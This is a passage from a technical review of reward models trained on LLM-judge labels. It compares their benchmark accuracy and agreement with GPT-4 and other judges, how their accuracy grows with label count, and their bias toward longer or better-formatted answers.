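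Lambert and colleagues tested most of these models, along with several versions of GPT-4 prompted as judges. The averages below weight the four main sections equally, as Zhou and colleagues do. The averages leave out the older preference sets, where UltraRM has an advantage because it trained on the same sources.

| Model | Source of preference labels | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
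|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, January 2024 | (judge) | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | (judge) | 95.3 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Starling-RM-34B | GPT-4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | GPT-4 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 79.0 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | GPT-4 | 95.8 | 58.3 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | GPT-4 | 97.5 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 74.7 |
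| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | GPT-4 | 98.0 | 45.6 | 85.8 | 58.0 | 71.9 |
| UltraRM-13b | GPT-4 and people | 96.4 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 |

The GPT-4 versions in the table are newer than the ones that labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar in 2023. If OpenAI improved GPT-4's judgment after that, the gaps overstate how much accuracy the reward models lost in distillation.

Starling-RM-34B scores slightly higher than GPT-4 in three of the four sections. It scores lower overall only because of Chat Hard, where it trails by 17 points. In one group of 134 pairs from that section, an answer to the question asked is compared with a well-written answer to a similar question. The 7B and 34B Starling models both chose correctly on only 31.3% of these pairs. On Reasoning, however, the 7B model scored 58.0 and the 34B model scored 88.5. Both were trained on the same rankings, so the larger model's ability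 to tell working code from broken code must have come mostly from its base model, Yi 34B.

The Tulu 2 series is a cleaner test of size because its models share the same training data. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised the average by 4.3 points, narrowing the gap to GPT-4 from 11 points to about seven. Most of the improvement came in Safety. Starling-RM-34B scored higher than the 70B model with half as many parameters. The two families differ in base model, dataset and training method, so this comparison can't show which of these made up for the smaller size.

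UltraRM's low average is mainly due to its Safety and Reasoning scores. On Safety, it preferred the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests and 21% of offensive ones, but it was right on 94.8% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. Lambert and colleagues see this as the behaviour of a model trained for helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. GPT-4 scores 87 in the same section, which suggests that UltraRM copied it badly.

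Alternatively, UltraRM may have failed because it accurately reproduced GPT-4's labels. A judge is a model together with its instructions, and UltraFeedback's instructions asked about following the request, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Under those instructions, GPT-4 might well have scored the compliant answer higher. RewardBench can't distinguish between the two explanations because it prompts GPT-4 with different instructions from the ones that produced the labels.

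The choice of pairs also matters. Zephyr-7b-alpha and Zephyr-7b-beta are DPO models trained on differently filtered versions of UltraFeedback. According to Lambert and colleagues, the filtering is the only difference between them. Alpha scored 74.3 on Safety and beta scored 61.0, even though both were trained on labels from the same judge.

### How these models rank on newer tests

The RewardBench results above are from 2024, when the best open reward model already had a higher official score than any GPT-4 version tested. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, the Tulu 2.5 students score about 10 to 25 points below GPT-4o. The table combines results from Liu and colleagues, who made RM-Bench, with later ones from *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose.

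| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B, the strongest version | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 83.4 | 75.6 | 58.7 | 72.5 |
| Tulu 2.5 70B, mixed preference data | 72.8 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 63.0 |
| Tulu 2.5 70B, UltraFeedback | 78.3 | 64.8 | 45.4 | 62.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, Nectar sample, DPO | 86.7 | 64.3 | 25.4 | 58.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, Nectar sample, scalar | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 | 54.1 |
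| Tulu 2.5 13B, UltraFeedback, scalar | 55.2 | 48.1 | 40.1 | 47.8 |

The 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback is 9.7 points less accurate than GPT-4o. The gap is 5 points on easy comparisons, where the better answer is also more elaborate, and 13 points on hard ones, where the worse answer is more elaborate. Training on a broader mixture of preference data left average accuracy almost unchanged but raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 5 points.

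The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored slightly below chance. The 70B model learned something useful from the same data, so the low score looks more like the result of a failed training run or a technical fault in testing than a sign of poor GPT-4 labels. A released model's score reflects such errors as well as the quality of its labels.

Two of the 13B students were trained on the same Nectar sample, one with DPO and the other as a scalar reward model. The DPO model has the higher average, but it chose the more elaborate answer so often that it scored 25.4% on hard comparisons, 20 points below the scalar model. The same judge's labels can evidently produce students that behave quite differently, and neither student's pattern of scores resembles GPT-4o's.

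GPT-4o's score is less certain than it appears in the table. Zhou and colleagues measured it at 67.6 on RM-Bench, almost five points below the table's figure, presumably with another prompt or another version of the model. If their score were used instead, the 70B student's gap would be half as large.

A third comparison uses human votes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a test from 16,038 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. The team includes some of Starling's developers. The answers come from 20 strong assistants, most already tuned on preferences, so many of the differences between answers are subtle.

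| Model | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 67.7 |
| Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model tested | 66.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 59.8 |
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 58.9 |

Starling-RM-34B is 4.8 points behind GPT-4o and third among the 13 reward models tested. ArmoRM, which had beaten Starling-RM-34B by more than seven points on RewardBench's official score, scored only 60.6 on this test. The 7B Starling model did slightly worse than always choosing the longer answer would. When people preferred the shorter answer, both Starling models agreed with them on only 39% of votes, while GPT-4o agreed on 50 to 53%, depending on the prompt. The Starling models therefore favor long answers considerably more than GPT-4o does, though the GPT-4 version that ranked Nectar might have shared this bias.

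GPT-4o's accuracy is only 67.7%, which also makes the students look closer to it than they are. By the formula from the last section, a 4.8-point loss against a judge with that accuracy corresponds to about 14% random disagreement, and the 7B model's 8.8-point loss corresponds to about 25%. These figures are rough because length bias causes disagreement that isn't random.

All of these students now score well below newer reward models. On RM-Bench, the strongest RM-R1 model scores 21 points above the best Tulu 2.5 student and 11 above GPT-4o, and the better 7B RM-R1 model matches GPT-4o at 72.4. The older students are still useful as evidence about distillation, but their rankings are a poor starting point for choosing a reward model today.

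### Agreement with GPT-4 on the pairs it labelled

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison measured this agreement directly in PAJAMA, a project that replaces language-model judges with short computer programs. For comparison with the programs, they trained reward models on GPT-4's existing labels for two public datasets. These were JudgeLM's training collection and Prometheus, which includes a written scoring rubric with each example. GPT-4 also supplied the test labels for both, so "accuracy" on these tests means agreement with GPT-4.

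In the newer study, *Codifying the Judge* (2026), Huang, Qiu and Sala trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for one pass over 20,000 pairs from each dataset, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They also report how often various prompted models, with no training on the task, agree with GPT-4's verdict.

| Agreement with GPT-4's labels | Prometheus | JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 3B student | 97.2% | 90.2% |
| The same 3B model, prompted | 94.1% | 83.7% |
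| Gemma 3 4B, prompted | 97.9% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 97.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| A committee of Python programs | 88.8% | 81.1% |

The student's 97.2% is weak evidence that it closely copies GPT-4, because the Prometheus pairs are easy and most competent judges give the same answer to them. Gemma 3 4B, which is only a little larger than the student, reaches 97.9% when prompted, and eight Python programs that can do little more than count words, headings and similar features reach 88.8%.

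JudgeLM's pairs are more informative. On these pairs, training raised the 3B model's agreement with GPT-4 from 83.7% to 90.2%, about half of the way to GPT-4.1, even though the scalar student must score each answer alone and the prompted model can compare them. A prompted 7B model still agrees with GPT-4 more often than the trained 3B student. At this scale, doubling the model's size seems to improve agreement more than training on 20,000 of the judge's labels.

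The tests may slightly overstate every model's agreement with GPT-4. The researchers removed ties, ambiguous pairs and pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly, which are the cases where a reward model is most likely to disagree with GPT-4. This may help explain why agreement is so much higher than the 73 to 74% that Mahan and colleagues found on UltraFeedback.

The same students did much worse on RewardBench, scoring near the 50 expected from guessing. The one trained on Prometheus averaged 52.2 and the one trained on JudgeLM 57.5, while the January 2024 version of GPT-4 scores 85.9. On dangerous requests, the Prometheus student preferred the refusal only 10% of the time. JudgeLM-7B's performance also dropped, but less, when Huang, Qu and colleagues tested it on multi-turn conversations instead of its own test set.

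*Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025), the project's earlier study, reports far better scores for students trained from a smaller base model, Gemma 2B, on larger versions of the same two datasets (about 60,000 and 56,000 pairs). The scores of 52 and 58 therefore shouldn't be blamed on the GPT-4 labels.

| Student of GPT-4's labels | Agreement, own dataset | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
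|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Prometheus (2025) | not reported | 91.9 | 38.4 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Prometheus (2026) | 97.2% | 68.4 | 38.8 | 55.7 |
| Gemma 2B, JudgeLM (2025) | 82.9% | 95.3 | 48.7 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, JudgeLM (2026) | 90.2% | 67.9 | 38.8 | 65.1 |

Over these three sections, the older students score 15 to 17 points higher on average than the newer ones. Zhou and colleagues' student, trained from the same 3B base model on half as many labels from GPT-4o, scored 70.3 on the full benchmark. Either the 20,000 pairs were not varied enough, or something in the 2026 training run damaged the model's general ability. It is hard to tell which, because the paper reports only one run per dataset.

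In the JudgeLM rows, agreement and benchmark accuracy also move in opposite directions. The 2026 student agreed with GPT-4 more often on its own dataset, although that test was filtered, and was less accurate in all three of these RewardBench sections. In a better-controlled example, Mahan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning and then give a verdict, using GPT-4's UltraFeedback labels in two ways. In one, the model generated its own reasoning and learned to favour reasoning that led to GPT-4's verdict. In the other, it learned from justifications written with the right verdict already provided.

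| Training on UltraFeedback, after three rounds | Agreement with GPT-4 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning, with DPO | 73.6% | 82.6 |
| Justifications of a known verdict | 73.2% | 69.5 |

Both columns use a majority vote over 32 attempts. The two students match GPT-4 equally often on familiar pairs but score 13 points apart on RewardBench, so a developer who tested only familiar pairs would miss the difference. The second student scored 75.8 on RewardBench after its first round and lost more than six points over the next two, while its agreement with GPT-4 hardly changed. It finished below the untrained model, which scored 75.2 with reasoning and the same voting procedure.

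The two students write text rather than scalar scores, so they are only partly comparable to reward models. Even so, a test on held-out pairs from the training source can't show that a student has learned how the judge decides, because several different rules fit those pairs about equally well but give different results on pairs from other sources.

### Labels from small programs

The 2026 PAJAMA study mainly tested whether cheap programs could replace GPT-4 as the labeller. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs for each dataset. Each program is a short Python function that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score based on one of ten rubrics, such as relevance, readability or density of specific evidence. The researchers put the scores on a common scale and turned the difference between two answers' scores into a vote, or an abstention if the difference was too small. They kept the most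 accurate programs (8 for Prometheus, 21 for JudgeLM) and combined their votes, giving more weight to programs that seemed reliable.

This method still relies a little on GPT-4's judgment, because the researchers used 500 GPT-4-labeled pairs per dataset to set the voting thresholds and select the programs.

They then relabelled the same 20,000 pairs with the programs and trained the same 3B model on the result.

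| Labels | Labelling cost | Agreement with GPT-4 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $364 | 97.2% | 52.23 |
| Prometheus, programs | $7 | 92.2% | 55.83 |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296 | 90.2% | 57.52 |
| JudgeLM, programs | $6 | 82.8% | 61.57 |

The reward models trained on the programs' labels agreed with GPT-4 less often than those trained on GPT-4's labels, but scored 3.60 and 4.05 points higher on RewardBench. If this held generally, labels from a few word-counting programs would produce more accurate reward models than labels from GPT-4.

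The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because all four students score close to chance, where small random differences in training can easily change how the models rank. The gains are also uneven. With Prometheus, the program labels raised accuracy by 11 points on Chat but lowered it by 9 points on Chat Hard. With JudgeLM, nearly half of the total gain came from Reasoning, and almost all of that came from the mathematics pairs, where accuracy rose from 83.0% to 97.5%. On the code pairs, both JudgeLM students scored slightly below 50%.

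A 3B model that can't tell working code from broken code probably hasn't learned to check mathematics either. Each mathematics pair contains a human reference solution and a flawed solution written by a language model, so the two may look different. Lambert and colleagues warn that the formats in this section could contain such accidental cues, and a student trained on labels that reward visible structure might have learned to rely on one.

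In the 2025 study, by contrast, reward models trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher over the three sections, by 12 points on Prometheus and 16 on JudgeLM. Those trained on labels from the study's programs, 52 functions written by GPT-4o, scored two to nine points higher on Chat Hard but far lower on Chat and Reasoning. The 2026 programs are better, but the reward models trained on their labels still score well below the 2025 models trained on GPT-4's labels. The programs therefore beat GPT-4 as a labeller only in the study where the models trained on GPT-4's labels did unusually badly. The programs cost a fiftieth as much as GPT-4, so they can be attractive without beating it.

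### What a leaderboard score leaves open

Most public leaderboards list only accuracy, and two accuracies narrow down a student's agreement with its judge surprisingly little. Starling-RM-34B and the January 2024 version of GPT-4 are a good example, since their averages are only 3.2 points apart. Applying the bounds from the first section to each part of RewardBench gives the following range for their agreement:

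| Section | Lowest possible | If errors were independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 92% | 92% | 98% |
| Chat Hard | 32% | 54% | 83% |
| Safety | 75% | 78% | 99% |
| Reasoning | 75% | 78% | 98% |
| Average | 69% | 76% | 95% |

The published scores are consistent with Starling agreeing with GPT-4 95% of the time, which would make it an excellent copy, or 76% of the time, which is the rate for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. They even allow 69% agreement, which would mean that Starling avoids GPT-4's errors and makes different ones.

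Researchers could use Lambert and colleagues' released scores to replace this range with an exact figure for the 2024 judge. Agreement with the version of GPT-4 that ranked Nectar is harder to measure, because it requires labelled pairs that the student has never seen. UltraFeedback and Nectar were released without test sets, as Lambert and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't be sure which of GPT-4's labels a released model was trained on.

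## How many judge-labelled pairs are needed?

On a narrow task, 5,000 to 25,000 labels seem to close most of the accuracy gap between a student and its judge. General-purpose students are still improving at 10,000 pairs and probably well beyond, although each further gain takes many more labels. The published learning curves differ most in the early stage. In one experiment the student learned something useful from 128 pairs, while in another it learned almost nothing from 2,000.

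### The first few thousand pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) published the earliest curve of student accuracy against number of training pairs for a prompted judge in *RLAIF*, the first version of the study whose summary results appear above. They drew random subsets of different sizes from about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries labelled by PaLM 2 L, trained a student on each subset and tested it against human choices. The student trained on 128 pairs matched the human choice about 60% of the time. The one trained on 5,000 pairs, roughly a twentieth of the data, was nearly as accurate as a student trained on all of them.

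In the 2024 version of the study, full-data accuracy is 74.2%. If that figure also holds for the earlier experiment, about 40% of the student's total gain over guessing came from the first 128 pairs, and very little came from the last 87,000.

Lee and colleagues plotted the same curve for reward models trained on human labels. It had a similar shape, except that accuracy kept rising slowly as the data grew. This is probably due to the advantage described earlier. These models are trained and tested on labels that reflect the same annotators' tastes, which a model can't learn from more of the judge's labels.

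However, a student may still be getting closer to its judge after its accuracy appears to plateau. If its disagreements with the judge are random and the judge is 78% accurate, one more point of agreement raises the student's accuracy by only 0.56 points. Agreement could therefore rise by several points after 5,000 pairs and barely show on a plot of accuracy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that students improved much more slowly at first. Their labeller, a six-billion-parameter reward model, scored two answers to the same instruction, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as better. The researchers generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held back 10% for testing and trained students with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of the rest. Below about 2,000 comparisons, students of every size did little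 better than chance. Above that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

It is odd that a student with a thousand times as many parameters needs about the same number of labels to start learning. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their setup, so 2,000 labels is a poor rule of thumb for other projects.

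Smaller datasets also mean shorter training runs, so the researchers tested whether the problem was too little training rather than too little data. They compared one pass over 2,000 pairs with four passes over the same 2,000 and one pass over 8,000 different pairs. The last two runs involve the same amount of training. A student that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693.

| Training data | Loss on held-out pairs | Highest accuracy consistent with that loss |
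|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 56% |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 57% |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 64% |

The last column assumes that the student's probabilities are well calibrated, so that it is right on 70% of the pairs it gives a probability of 0.7. Four passes over the old labels achieved about a quarter of what the new labels did, and made no difference to how well the student selected good answers. The researchers chose these sizes to fall on either side of the sudden improvement, so the contrast may be smaller with larger datasets.

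Zhou and colleagues tested the same range with prompted judges, by training their baseline students on 1,000 prompts instead of 10,000.

| Judge and benchmark | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 50.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, RewardBench | 64.6 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o, RM-Bench | 48.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, RM-Bench | 51.9 | 56.7 |

With 1,000 prompts, GPT-4o's student was not detectably better than chance on either benchmark, while Qwen3-14B's student was well above chance on RewardBench. Label quality is unlikely to explain this 14-point difference, because the two judges differ in accuracy by only 1.5 points, as do their students at 10,000 prompts.

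More likely, results from runs this short depend heavily on luck. One pass over 1,000 pairs in batches of 16 gives the student's new output layer only about 60 updates, and its random starting weights may decide whether it gets off the ground in that time. Several runs per judge would show whether that is right. The benchmark scores were still climbing steeply between the two sizes, so 10,000 prompts is unlikely to be the end of the curve for this recipe. (Recipes that take more than a bare verdict from the judge need far fewer prompts.)

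### Diminishing returns

The longest curve, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label the comparisons, and their students were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, sampled 600 answers to each from a single 4B chat model and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest version to all 1,000 in the largest.

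They tested each student by using it to select answers. For 128 new prompts they generated 8,192 answers each, let the student pick its highest-scoring answer from a random group of N, and recorded how far the labeller's score for that answer exceeded the labeller's average. This gain usually rises with N at first. In very large groups it can level off or fall, because the student's top pick is increasingly an answer that it overrates. The researchers therefore took the gain at the best N for each student. It closely followed

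gain = a + b √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to the data.

The formula comes from a simple model of selection in which the labeller's scores for all possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and, in this model, gives no information about any others, so a student can at best find the highest-scoring of those 2M. The highest of n independent draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, which limits the gain to roughly σ√(2 log 2M). Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons gets within a constant factor of this limit, even when the labels are noisy.

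The test prompts and their answers were all new, so real students could only succeed by generalising from features of the text. The theoretical model has no such features and allows for generalisation only through a constant p, the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, which multiplies M inside the logarithm. The theory therefore suggests a shape for the curve but doesn't really explain why reward models should follow it.

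If the constants are ignored, going from 5,000 to 50,000 comparisons multiplies the gain by

√(log 50,000 / log 5,000) = √(10.82 / 8.52) ≈ 1.13

Increasing the data tenfold, from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs, adds about 13%. Another tenfold increase, to 500,000, would add about 10%. These estimates leave out the fitted curves' intercept, so the true percentages depend on a and b.

The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the 0.6B student, √(log M) explains 99.2% of the variation in gain and log M explains 99.0%. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M. Using log M instead would change the 13% to 27%. Statistical tests favour √(log M) for the two larger students. Growth proportional to √M or M fits far worse, explaining 80% and 57% of the variation respectively for the smallest student.

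The formula describes the gain from selection, and pairwise accuracy may not follow the same curve. A textbook approximation gives a rough conversion from one to the other. If the student's and labeller's scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the gain at a fixed N is proportional to ρ, and the two models agree on a random pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Raising ρ by 13%, from 0.60 to 0.68, would lift agreement from 70.5% to 73.7%. On these assumptions, a tenfold increase in labels raises agreement by about three points.

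Two details of the experiment make its figures hard to apply to other setups. Every student made a single pass over the data in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. The curve therefore mixes the effects of more labels and longer training. Also, 5,000 comparisons in this design cover only about 17 prompts. A typical preference dataset has one pair per prompt, so the same number of comparisons would cover 5,000 prompts, and the student would probably learn more from them.

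A bigger limitation of both this experiment and the one by Gao and colleagues is that the labeller is itself a scalar reward model, so a scalar student could in principle copy it exactly. A prompted judge can give circular or order-dependent verdicts, so a student's agreement with it should level off sooner. The two curves are therefore better evidence of how fast students learn than of where their agreement with a prompted judge levels off.

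For a prompted judge, the most informative data come from a narrower task. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) worked with an assistant that answers questions by searching a text collection, reading what it retrieves and reasoning about what to do next. They wanted to reward it for using the retrieved text, so they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to read each retrieved passage and the reasoning that followed, and to output 1 if the reasoning took the passage into account and 0 if it didn't. They then trained smaller models on these labels.

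The experiment was run twice, first with 6,000 training labels and a test set of 2,000 examples, then with 24,000 labels and a different test set of 3,000. Claude also judged the test examples again to measure how often it repeated its own verdict.

| Agreement with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels | 6,000 labels | 24,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 71.8% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 84.7% | 87.4% |
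| Qwen2.5 14B, before training | 78.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, after training | 87.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run again | 95.1% | 92.0% |

Increasing the training labels from 6,000 to 24,000 reduced the gap between the 14B student's agreement with Claude's labels and Claude's agreement with its own labels on a second pass from 7.6 points to 2.1. The student's raw agreement rose by less than three points, but the second test set was harder. Both untrained models and Claude itself agreed with the labels about three points less often on it. Training on 6,000 labels closed 54% of the gap between the untrained 14B model and Claude's second pass, and training on 24,000 closed 87%. For the 7B student, the shares were 55% and 80%.

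The 14B student's true shortfall may be slightly larger than 2.1 points, because the ceiling on its agreement would be about 96% if Claude is slightly unreliable on every example. Even then, more labels of this kind could have improved the student only a little. The labels are yes-or-no verdicts on single items rather than rankings of two answers, but the students served the same purpose as a reward model.

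Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) studied a much broader task in *JudgeLM*. They trained text-writing students with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 3,500 to 100,000 of GPT-4's judgments, covering instructions from several public collections and answers from 11 language models. Performance improved with both the number of judgments and the size of the student.

### Why the thresholds differ

Broader tasks generally need more labelled pairs. A student that only compares Reddit summaries has to learn a few criteria, such as whether a summary covers the main point and reads well. The search study uses the same question for every example. A general-purpose reward model must learn the judge's criteria for code, mathematics, refusals, essays and factual answers, and a random sample of 5,000 pairs may contain only a few hundred of each. Zhou and colleagues also tested their students out-of-domain, where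 10,000 labels can be too few even if they would be enough for new pairs from the training source.

The students that reached 60% accuracy from 128 pairs must already have had useful features, because 128 labels are too few to teach a model what a good summary is. They began from a model that the researchers had tuned to write Reddit summaries, which is close to ideal preparation. The OpenAI students began from ordinary GPT-3-style pretrained models, some of them tiny.

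With enough labels, a model that initially agrees less with the judge can catch up. In the search study, five open models agreed with Claude on 67% to 82% of the smaller test set before training. After training on 6,000 labels, all five agreed with it on 85% to 88%, and a 4B model finished within 1.5 points of the best 14B model. Catching up is probably easier on a single yes-or-no question than on general preferences, where the larger models trained on GPT-4 labels, described above, did far better on code than the smaller ones.

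**Noise and close calls.** Suppose a share η of the labels is wrong at random. The average signal in each label shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η while the scatter stays about the same, so the student needs roughly

1 / (1 − 2η)²

times as many labels to learn equally well. With 10% random errors that is 1.6 times as many, with 20% it is 2.8 times, and with 30% it is more than six times.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect directly by drawing each label at random, with probabilities that depended on the gap between the labeller's two scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The gain still followed the same slow-growing curve, though the points fit it less closely. By the formula, that error rate would require nine times as much data. The actual increase was probably smaller, because most of the errors would have fallen on pairs with similar scores, where a wrong label does the least harm.

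The labels in the OpenAI experiment had no random errors, so these can't explain its slow start. The pairs may explain part of it. Both answers came from the same model, so many pairs were probably near ties, and the labeller picked a winner however small the difference. The Reddit summaries in a pair came from different models and may have been easier to tell apart. A new output layer could well learn more from a few hundred pairs with a clear winner than from 2,000 near ties.

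Noise in the test labels also limits measured agreement, and more training data can't remove that limit. If this noise held the UltraFeedback students to 73 to 74% agreement, even a million more training labels might barely raise the figure.

### More labels or a better judge?

Lee and colleagues, who had three sizes of judge to compare, concluded from their early plateau that money is better spent on a larger judge than on more labels.

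| Judge | Accuracy on confident human labels | Same position preferred after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |

A simple calculation supports them, at least for students past the steep part of the curve. If a student agrees with its judge on 90% of pairs and disagrees at random on the rest, replacing PaLM 2 S with PaLM 2 L raises the student's expected accuracy from 69.0% to 72.4%. More PaLM 2 S labels would produce the same gain only if they raised agreement from 90% to 97%. That seven-point increase is larger than the one the search study got from quadrupling its labels, even after allowing for the harder test.

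On the steep part of the curve, however, adding prompts helps more than any realistic change of judge would. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 prompts raised the two baseline students' RewardBench scores by 20 and 7 points.

The number of pairs needed also depends on the kind of mistakes the weaker judge makes. More data can average out random errors. If all of the PaLM judges' errors were random, the formula above implies that one label from PaLM 2 L would be worth about 1.4 from PaLM 2 S, or about five from PaLM 2 XS. Systematic errors, such as a preference for longer answers or a misconception about how some piece of code works, affect every similar pair in the same way, so extra labels train the student to reproduce them more reliably. Position bias is strongest in the smallest judge, but averaging over both answer orders largely cancels it.

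The largest test of quantity against quality is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from Skywork AI. The researchers gathered tens of millions of preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many of them labelled by language models. Adding 12 million of these pairs unfiltered did not improve on a reward model trained on a small, carefully chosen starting set. When the researchers first filtered the pairs using human checks, language models and reward models, accuracy kept rising as the data grew. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8B model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70B parameters.

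Wrong labels caused part of the problem. When the team reversed the labels on pairs that had failed its checks and added those pairs back to the training data, results improved further.

In a smaller experiment, the Skywork team compared ways of filtering the same batch of public pairs. Filtering by a panel of language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. When the panel also saw similar examples that people had already labelled, the resulting reward model scored 0.9 points higher than the plain panel's, so in effect prompting alone improved the judge.

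The public pairs mix verdicts from many labellers with different standards, and a student can't satisfy them all, so 12 million labels from one good judge might still be useful. But these results suggest that more labels won't make up for poor or contradictory ones. A small test by Zhou and colleagues on Arabic preference pairs supports this. Skywork's 8B model, which they list as trained on 40 million pairs, scored 81.3%, while another 8B model scored 83.2% after training on only 70,000 pairs designed to counter common biases in evaluators.

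Many projects don't have to make this choice, because labels are cheap. Huang, Qiu and Sala estimate that GPT-4's labels cost less than two cents a pair, so 100,000 pairs would cost under $2,000. The trade-off matters when the judge reasons at length or when people have to check its work.

A better judge makes the student more accurate by giving it better verdicts to copy, but the student may not copy them any more closely, and may copy them less closely if they depend on subtler reasoning. To find out whether more labels or a better judge is needed, a developer can train one student on half of the labels and another on all of them, then measure how often each agrees with a second run of the judge on held-out pairs. If agreement is clearly higher with all the labels but still below the judge's own repeatability, more labels should help. If agreement has levelled off near that repeatability,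 any further gain in accuracy has to come from a better judge.

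## On which answers do student and judge disagree?

In published results, student and judge disagree most on pairs where the worse answer is longer or better formatted. On such pairs in RM-Bench, GPT-4o picks the better answer 48% of the time and its student 14%. Student and judge also disagree on pairs of nearly equal quality, but this does little harm. Their disagreement on answers unlike those in the training pairs can be much more harmful. Judges sometimes give circular verdicts, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which a student that gives each answer a single score cannot reproduce. With a strong judge, these verdicts seem to explain only a few percentage points of disagreement.

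Researchers rarely publish the student's and judge's verdicts on individual pairs, so most of the evidence is each model's accuracy on each kind of pair. The gap between the two models' accuracies gives only the minimum rate at which they disagree.

### Style and length

Style favours the better answer in RM-Bench's easy comparisons and the worse answer in its hard ones. The table gives the accuracies Zhou and colleagues report, followed by estimates of how strongly quality (q) and style (b) affect each model's choices.

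| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | q | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.8 | 70.9 | 48.2 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Its student, 10,000 prompts | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| Its student, 1,000 prompts | 86.2 | 47.8 | 10.3 | −0.06 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 71.7 | 52.1 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Its student, 10,000 prompts | 89.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| Untrained 3B model as judge | 69.6 | 49.4 | 34.3 | −0.02 | 0.46 |
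| 3B student of Skywork's own pairs and labels | 81.7 | 64.5 | 43.2 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o's main student is 11.7 points less accurate than GPT-4o on average. It is 8 points more accurate on easy comparisons but 35 points less accurate on hard ones.

A student that rewards style would produce exactly this pattern. Suppose a model's score for an answer is the sum of a quality part and a style part. Let q be the average lead that the better answer has on quality, and b the bonus that the more elaborate answer gets for style. Both are measured against the spread of the quality lead from pair to pair. If that lead follows a bell curve, the three accuracies are

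easy: Φ(q + b)  normal: Φ(q)  hard: Φ(q − b)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The normal accuracy gives q, and the distance between the easy and hard accuracies gives b. The fit is only rough, partly because RM-Bench has three levels of style and the formula has two.

For GPT-4o, the quality lead and the style bonus are about the same size, so they cancel out on hard comparisons and its accuracy is close to 50%. In the 3B student, the style bonus is four times as large as the quality lead, so the elaborate answer nearly always scores higher. Training on GPT-4o's labels made the student more sensitive to quality but also more than doubled its style bonus.

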